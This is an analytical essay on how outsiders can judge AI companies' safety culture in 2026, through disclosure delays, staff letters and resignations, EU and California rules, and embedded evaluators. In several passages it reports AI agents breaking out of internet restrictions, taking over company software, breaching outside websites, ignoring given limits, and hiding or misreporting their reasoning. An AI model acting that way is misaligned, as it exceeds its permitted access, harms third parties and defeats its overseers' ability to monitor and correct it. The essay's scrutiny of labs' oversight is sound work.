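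It explains the wiki case less well. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI employees had known of the incident for weeks and told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this did not address the claim about executives. Ten days before it acknowledged the incident, the company had published a long account of improvised message boards that did not mention the wiki.

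The report of the Medicare breach may also have been passed on slowly inside OpenAI. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report from Head Topics, says that Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the government received formal notice. Altman may not have known of the breach by then, which would mean that the report had not reached him in about three weeks, even though he was about to meet the government whose website had been broken into.

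### What OpenAI's leaders did

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's leaders had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible by 25 July. They also delayed the training of the company's most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training that prepares models for release, while OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

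On 20 September an agent in training again got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

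Like the earlier delay of Astra, the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 is fairly strong evidence of tone from the top. The news also came from a newspaper, which makes it less likely that OpenAI staged the decision to impress outsiders. But business customers would not want a model that ignores its limits, and OpenAI might have held it back for that reason alone.

The pauses also came when regulators, journalists and customers were watching. In early July, when nobody outside the company knew of the problem, OpenAI had resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of its software. Leaders may have learned from what followed, or they may act more cautiously when others are watching. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know about a pause that OpenAI ordered before anyone outside was paying attention.

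Kwon's testimony is weaker evidence than the pauses, because apologizing is easy. Altman declined to appear, although sending an executive as senior as Kwon did show that OpenAI took the hearing seriously (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon also gave the committee details that someone could check. He said that the week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. If so, the company had cut its notification time from at least 29 days to two, though one case during a public scandal doesn't prove that its usual practice has changed.

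He also said that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now went to making models behave as intended. In 2023 the company promised 20% to its Superalignment team, which never received it, so outsiders have good reason to want the new figure audited. OpenAI's figures for its search for other incidents are at least consistent with each other. It reported spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors, or roughly $3 per processor per hour, which is a plausible price.

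### Is a long delay a bad sign?

Outsiders can easily see how long a company took to publish an incident, but the delay is easy to misread because it reflects both the company's ability to notice problems and its willingness to admit them. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents, notice two of them immediately, and report those two five days later. The first company looks no further, while the second searches its old records, finds the other eight, which are on average 200 days old, and reports them five days after finding them. The second company's average delay from event to report is 165 days, compared with five at the first, even though it reported incidents just as quickly once it noticed them and told eight more victims.

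The same problem affects the real cases. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and Kwon said the company would review tests going back to November 2025. If it finds a breach from that month, the total delay will be close to a year, but without the review nobody would ever know about the breach. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of Australian government sites. That is much better evidence than silence from a company that has not looked, although its strength depends on how well Anthropic's search works.

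The time between learning of an incident and telling the victim is a better measure, since searching old records does not lengthen it. Companies also have fewer excuses for delay here. Security teams often keep a weakness secret until it is fixed, so that criminals can't use it. Police may ask for silence during an investigation, and lawyers worry that an early statement will be wrong or count as an admission. The first two reasons justify waiting to tell the public, but they seldom justify not telling the victim, who usually has to make the repair. The lawyers' worry does apply to telling victims, but delaying for that reason puts the company's interests ahead of theirs.

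A company can still manipulate this measure by choosing when it "learned" of an incident. OpenAI counts from 20 July, when its staff connected their own alert to Hugging Face, and it told Hugging Face the same day. Counting from the first sighting of unauthorised internet access in late May gives a delay of about eight weeks. OpenAI's choice is defensible because the May activity was not the July attack. But some agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create files on its site in May. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the later breach, which outsiders cannot verify.

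Six public cases are also too few to show that companies which disclose quickly have fewer or milder incidents, and nobody has shown this for AI developers. Information Age reported that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The dates are public for only a handful. OpenAI could publish the typical and longest times it took to notify these organisations without naming them. An auditor would then need to check those figures against internal messages, starting from when an employee first raised the alarm.

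OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them. In November the government said it would create such a duty (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Once the law sets a deadline, meeting it will be weaker evidence of a company's culture, because even a reluctant company will have to comply. Outsiders will then learn more from how hard a company searches for incidents that nobody else has noticed.

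## Employees speaking in public in 2026

From July to November 2026, AI company staff warned the public about their own industry through an open letter, a resignation, social media posts and anonymous interviews. Such warnings are easy for outsiders to see but hard to interpret. They may mean that staff feel safe to speak, or that staff raised concerns inside the company without result.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

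On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development across the industry, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

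The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said that OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

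Most of the people who signed, then, were not dissenting. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether staff feel free to contradict their managers. The letter OpenAI's staff signed in 2023 to bring Altman back was also weak evidence, for a similar reason.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on launch day, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, or 24% of the total. Six of the thirteen signatories (46%) of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter were anonymous. They were criticising AI companies, which probably explains much of the difference. The 2026 share is more surprising because the signatories' employers supported the letter. Some may have signed anonymously before they knew their company would endorse it, and others may have wanted to avoid attention.

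Outsiders can compare the 867 names with public profiles, and anyone listed falsely could object. For the anonymous entries, outsiders have to trust the organisers. The organisers knew the identity of at least one person listed under a pseudonym, an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who said he had signed with his real name.

Andrew Trask, whom Zvi quotes, compared the number of signatures that evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

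| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high for DeepMind alone, because some signatories work elsewhere in Google, and 10,219 is far too few people to be Google's whole workforce. The differences between companies also don't measure how free staff feel to speak publicly, because people who worry about AI may prefer to work at Anthropic, and the organisers may have had more contacts there.

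Seventy signatories added comments, which are more informative than the signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". OpenAI had said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Gao and Carroll went well beyond that under their own names, which suggests that they expected to keep their jobs.

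### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, was one of the named signatories. About six weeks later he resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

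He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The first of it would have vested at about the time the company's shares began trading. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. That equity may have made leaving easier for him than for a colleague whose savings were all in Anthropic.

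His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. Outsiders could check one of his claims, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two people still at Anthropic largely confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", a longer period than Coxon's. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

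Independent evidence also shows that such beliefs are common and not new, though it doesn't show that they are correct. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead people to cut corners. He said the mood at the company sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it helped staff justify pushing ahead. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. His statements don't support citing his resignation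 as proof that Anthropic broke its safety rules.

Some of Coxon's critics think his resignation was part of a coordinated plan to win regulation that favours the largest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice, including from people in AI safety. Researchers at non-profits quickly spread his statements, and some of those non-profits have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement concerned partly with preventing AI disasters. Their help could explain why so many people heard him, but not why Hubinger and Marks agreed with him in public when they still had jobs to lose.

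### How other staff responded

Coxon's views were familiar to his colleagues. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote to others, "Jacob took the group chat public." Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all".

Steele, Kirsch, Hubinger and Marks had all signed the July letter by name, so the new wave of public speech in September came partly from people who were already willing to speak and were now blunter. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said researchers had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. Even if a company promises not to punish people who raise concerns, their colleagues may still think them extreme.

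Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in the same week. It aims to strengthen safeguards and help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments." She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. Because she had already left, she risked less by announcing the group than a current employee would have. Her announcement doesn't show how many current staff have joined.

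Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gathered video testimonies on the same theme. One claim in them is that AI companies celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. Someone with access to promotion and bonus data could test this claim about tone from the top by comparing the two groups. Outside experts did something similar at Boeing when they worked out how little product safety counted towards executives' annual awards.

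### The anonymous sources of November

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

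Two dozen sources is a lot for a news report, but Mills describes them as people "familiar with the internal debates", and some worked outside the two companies. It is unknown how many were employees. Even if all were, they would be a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and a reporter looking for worried people will usually get an unrepresentative sample.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited its delay in training a recent model. Neither reply, as Mills quotes it, addressed the complaint about executives.

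Outsiders can partly check the claim that the companies have much stronger models than they have released, because both have published mathematical results from unreleased ones. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Evaluators with access to those models could test that. The complaint about executives is harder to check, and it seems to conflict with Marks's remark in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both could be true if he meant senior researchers and the November sources meant senior managers. An executive can also take the risk of extinction seriously without knowing the latest test results. Surveys at banks found that senior staff often viewed their own organisation too favourably, so the complaint is plausible, but only a survey that reports results by rank could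 confirm it at an AI company.

The year's main examples compare as follows.

| Who spoke | Under what name | Cost to the speaker | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | 76% gave their names | Low, since employers endorsed it | Most names and employers |
| Jacob Coxon | His own | His job and unvested equity | That colleagues share his fears |
| Hubinger and Marks | Their own | None known, but some risk to their careers | Their jobs and their stated beliefs |
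| Pamela Mishkin, for the coalition | Her own | Lower, since she had left OpenAI | That the group exists |
| Sources for the November report | None | Low unless their employer identifies them | Some technical claims, with access |

The named speakers mostly discussed the dangers of AI in general, while those who criticised their executives' judgement stayed anonymous. This suggests that staff feel safer warning about AI's dangers than criticising their executives.

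### Did staff feel safe, or did nobody listen?

The number of public critics at a company depends on at least three things:

public critics = worried staff × share not satisfied inside × share of those willing to speak publicly

Suppose two companies each have 200 worried employees. Managers at the first deal with concerns well, so only 20% of these employees remain dissatisfied, and half of those are willing to speak publicly. Managers at the second ignore most concerns, so 80% remain dissatisfied, but only one in eight of those is willing to speak publicly. Each company has 20 public critics, so an outsider can't tell from the count which company handles concerns better. Public criticism of a single company can also be partly a sign that employees feel able to speak and partly a sign that managers ignore their concerns.

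What happened to the people who spoke is more informative. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him, and Anthropic had issued no corporate response to the resignation when The Next Web covered it in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This supports the view that staff at Anthropic feel safe to speak. But Hubinger and Marks said something close to what their chief executive had already said, and Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". A harder test would be whether a current employee could publicly oppose a particular release and still have a good career at the company two years later. Retaliation can also be slow and hard to see. At Boeing, for example, managers could punish people through salaries and layoff rankings.

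Whether the speaker first raised the concern internally also matters. Coxon said he took his worries to his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, but decided that even safety work there would feel like "being complicit in the race". Anthropic's reporting system deals with suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, and he was not alleging one, so his account does not show that the system failed. His managers also had no power to end a race between several companies. For a concern about the whole industry, going to the public or the government may be the only sensible option, even for someone who trusts their employer completely.

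Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI, had a complaint that managers could have resolved. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports that before leaving, he shared an internal message accusing the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects. If he was right, his case is better evidence of a failed internal channel than Coxon's, although it attracted far less attention. Judging his claim would require seeing OpenAI's answer to his message and the research he said it had discouraged.

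Finally, outsiders can ask whether any decision changed. In the week Coxon resigned, AI workers urged top executives to pause development. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its competitors, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Anthropic later delayed the training of its next model. The timing suggests that staff had some influence, but the summer's incidents with AI agents had also given executives reason to slow down, and Amodei had already signed the July letter. Anthropic also released three more models over the following two months. An internal message in which an executive attributed a delay to the staff's objections would be much stronger evidence than the dates.

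### Who stays silent

Few xAI employees speak out compared with those at other AI companies. Zvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the July letter. Its parent company, SpaceX, also failed to comply with requests to send someone from its AI unit to an October hearing of the New York City Council, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had representatives (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). The silence of xAI's staff could mean that few of them are worried, that managers resolve their concerns, or that they are afraid to speak, and the silence alone is no reason to favour the most reassuring explanation.

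Only 62 Meta employees had signed the July letter at launch, which probably has more to do with how many of them work on advanced AI, or worry about it, than with fear. Meta's staff were evidently willing to oppose their employer in large numbers on an issue that affected them directly. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 of them had signed a petition against the company's plan to train AI on data about how they use their computers. Even so, a Meta worker in London who was organising a union asked Bansal for anonymity because of possible professional reprisal.

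Some worried employees risk more than others by speaking publicly, so those who do speak are not a random sample. Someone with valuable unvested shares loses more by resigning than someone whose shares have vested. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had usually worked there for years and so had presumably kept their stock. A foreign employee whose right to stay in the United States depends on the job may have to leave the country after losing it. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic signatory of the July letter, described himself as a foreign national in his public comment, but he was supporting a letter that his chief executive had signed, which was less risky than accusing that executive of wrongdoing.

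Career prospects also affect who speaks publicly. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR and later warned publicly that people "may not survive" the race to build machines smarter than humans. Safety researchers have more employers to choose from that welcome such views than salespeople or data-centre engineers do, so the public hears mostly from researchers. Employees can also spread the risk of speaking out by acting collectively. In May, Google DeepMind workers in Britain voted to unionise to oppose the company's supply of AI for military use. A union can complain without any one employee having to put their name to it.

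## Laws and inspection: what companies can be made to show

Employees who speak in public choose what to reveal, and their employers can decline to answer. A regulator or an inspector can question the company directly. By the end of 2026, the European Union and California had rules that explicitly address risk culture, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give outside evaluators access. Officials and evaluators can see much more of the resulting evidence than the public.

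### Seven indicators in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show that it complies another way.

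In Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The final text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists seven example indicators, the first three of which resemble the Financial Stability Board's indicators for banks. The seven are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company that has never surveyed its staff hasn't necessarily broken the code.

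The table shows who could observe each indicator. The middle column applies if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks for the evidence.

| Indicator | What the AI Office could see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Internal briefings and messages | Speeches and essays |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Records of key decisions | Almost nothing |
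| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Pay rules and reporting lines | Top executives' pay at listed companies |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Results, if the company runs a survey | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Staff use internal channels, and the company acts on their reports | Case records | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
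| The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year | The notices and the policy | The policy, if it is online |
| The company does not retaliate | Cases that someone reports | Disputes that become public |

Leaders could satisfy the code's own example of the first indicator by presenting the framework at a staff meeting, which takes very little effort. Measure 8.2 offers a better test, because it requires a company's governing bodies to monitor whether the people managing risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Office could use it to ask whether a safety team had received the computing power that company leaders promised. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, did not receive the computing power it was promised.

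Decision records are harder to interpret. If the minutes of a launch meeting contain no objections, the people there may have all agreed, or some may have been afraid to object. An official would learn more by reading the records of many launches and looking for a case where an objection changed the outcome.

The survey indicator is the most useful of the seven because it concerns what staff believe rather than what managers have written. But the code doesn't say who should collect the answers or whether the company must break them down by team and rank, which would matter as much here as it did in the surveys of bank staff.

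The drafters treated active use of reporting channels as a good sign only if the company also acts on the reports. So the Office could ask how many reports staff made, what the company did about them and how long cases stayed open.

Only the whistleblower policy is easy for the public to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs online. AIWI noted in its review of OpenAI's policy that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. A signatory can comply without publishing its policy, since the code requires only that workers have easy access to it.

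The indicator on retaliation protects people "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It is unclear whether "publishing" covers a newspaper article or only disclosure to authorities. Even if the wording were clear, neither the Office nor the public could easily establish why a company dismissed someone.

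### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the AI Act it can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories must keep track of their processes and key decisions about risk so that they can show them to the Office on request.

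What companies send to the Office is confidential under Article 78 of the Act, so outsiders may not learn whether officials have asked for a staff survey or what it found. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports on individual models where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require the summaries to cover staff surveys or internal complaints.

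The Office also needs enough people to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected it to apply to only about five to 15 companies, but still urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, which the Commission opened in November 2025.

The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are more demanding than its rules on culture. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. But the code's deadline is for informing officials, so a company could meet it without telling the victim.

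### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also, among other duties, publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement and the basic requirements of other laws.

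The protections for staff apply to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The company may not punish them for reporting these problems to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

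The Act sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
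- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Medicare breach fell far below this threshold, though an employee might argue that the same behaviour could cause far worse harm elsewhere. The right to report breaches of the Act is probably more useful from day to day. A large company must follow its published framework, so an employee who sees it break a commitment in the framework can report that as a breach. This also gives companies a reason to write goals instead of commitments into their frameworks, as Anthropic now often does.

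Large companies must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it receives a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that no report goes to an officer or director accused in it.

These requirements make parts of the companies' policies less informative. Since January 2026, even a reluctant company has needed something like Anthropic's anonymous line and quarterly updates to the board, which would look like signs of a good culture if they were voluntary. An outsider learns more from what a company offers beyond the legal minimum, such as OpenAI's coverage of contractors and concerns about lesser harms. But OpenAI's policy gives no deadline for responding to safety concerns, so staff with the gravest concerns have a stronger guarantee under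 the law than under the policy.

From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined figures on the employee reports that the office has reviewed. It will be the first official count of this kind, but it won't show how many concerns staff raised inside each company, or whether ten reports to the office came from one company or five. A low number in the first year could mean that people didn't know they could report. OpenAI's staff can find this out from the company's *Raising Concerns Policy* page, which lists the Attorney General's office among the agencies they may contact.

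The Attorney General can also sue. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he also alleged an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The state has yet to prove these accusations. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, and Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made Murati's 2022 memo public, so California's case could produce more evidence about culture than the annual report.

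### Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 combines similar protections for staff with audits from 2028. Auditors can look for problems that nobody has reported through a hotline. How much an audit would reveal about culture depends on what the auditor has to certify. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its written procedures could confirm that a reporting channel exists without asking whether anyone trusts it.

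Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Employers could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights, and someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double their lost pay. Unless Congress passes the bill, an AI researcher's legal protection will depend partly on the state they work in.

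### Promises of access in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, somewhat like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't penalise a company that hires an undemanding auditor. It also provides for a board committee, which OpenAI already had. Outsiders can easily see whether a board has such a committee, but not what its members ask.

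The companies then negotiated the details with the evaluators in private. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

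The companies were right to worry that an evaluator could pass trade secrets to a competitor. But the facts that matter most for judging a model's risk are sometimes the ones a competitor would most want.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company while doing other significant business with it. The EU's code similarly requires that an independent evaluator not depend on the company financially. Accenture is very large and may not need Anthropic's money, but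 its managers still have a reason to keep a valuable partner happy. Anthropic was also discussing trials in which non-profits would use their own funding.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That list should be one of the more useful documents the exercise produces, because OpenAI can keep an embarrassing refusal off it only by granting the request.

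Evaluators that AI companies don't pay still depend on those companies to invite them back, and they need another source of money to pay their staff. METR relies on donations but has accepted free access to companies' models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The terms are better than they were earlier in the year. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. Transluce has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information and Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside the company. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the board's safety committee, which may be the most valuable term for OpenAI itself because bad news can reach directors without passing through several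 layers of management.

### Whether evaluators can talk to staff

An evaluator who tests a model without speaking to anyone at the company can learn little about the company's culture. The main arrangements differ considerably in how much contact with staff they allow.

| Evaluator and company | Length | Contact with staff | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | About 15 interviews, plus staff survey results | Anthropic could remove anything non-public |
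| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | People OpenAI has approved | Nothing based on staff discussions without confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | People OpenAI has approved | Nothing on internal-only models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not settled in October | Allowed, according to Anthropic | Not settled in October |

Apollo's terms at OpenAI require its team to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and that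 it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Zvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

This rule works reasonably well for technical facts. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it found. But if the engineer said that colleagues were afraid to report the gap, there might be no record of their fear, and Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm an unflattering claim about itself. The rule stops evaluators from publishing gossip, but also from publishing much of the evidence about culture.

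Mother Jones concluded in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the assessments fell well short of what Altman had promised. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce agrees on the central point, since it described its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Zvi welcomed the agreements as voluntary work by credible organisations, but pointed out that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

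Staff may be reluctant to talk even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that they were dismissed for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his account.

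Whatever the grounds for the dismissals, colleagues who saw three people lose their jobs after working with outsiders have reason to be careful about what they tell the next evaluator. California's SB 53 would probably not protect them, because it covers reports to officials and to responsible people inside the company, not to outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

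The deepest outside look at an AI company in 2026 was METR's August-to-October study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study was separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR published its findings on 5 November. It also reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report after reading a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with good access was therefore able to question a company's judgement in public.

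But readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but it would be a poor reason to hide whether staff feel able to raise concerns, which wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

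The interviews and informal Slack polls in METR's study covered productivity, not safety culture, and staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the study shows that a company will let outsiders question its staff and see its surveys a few weeks before it sells shares to the public. An evaluator could use the same access to ask whether staff feel safe objecting to a launch.

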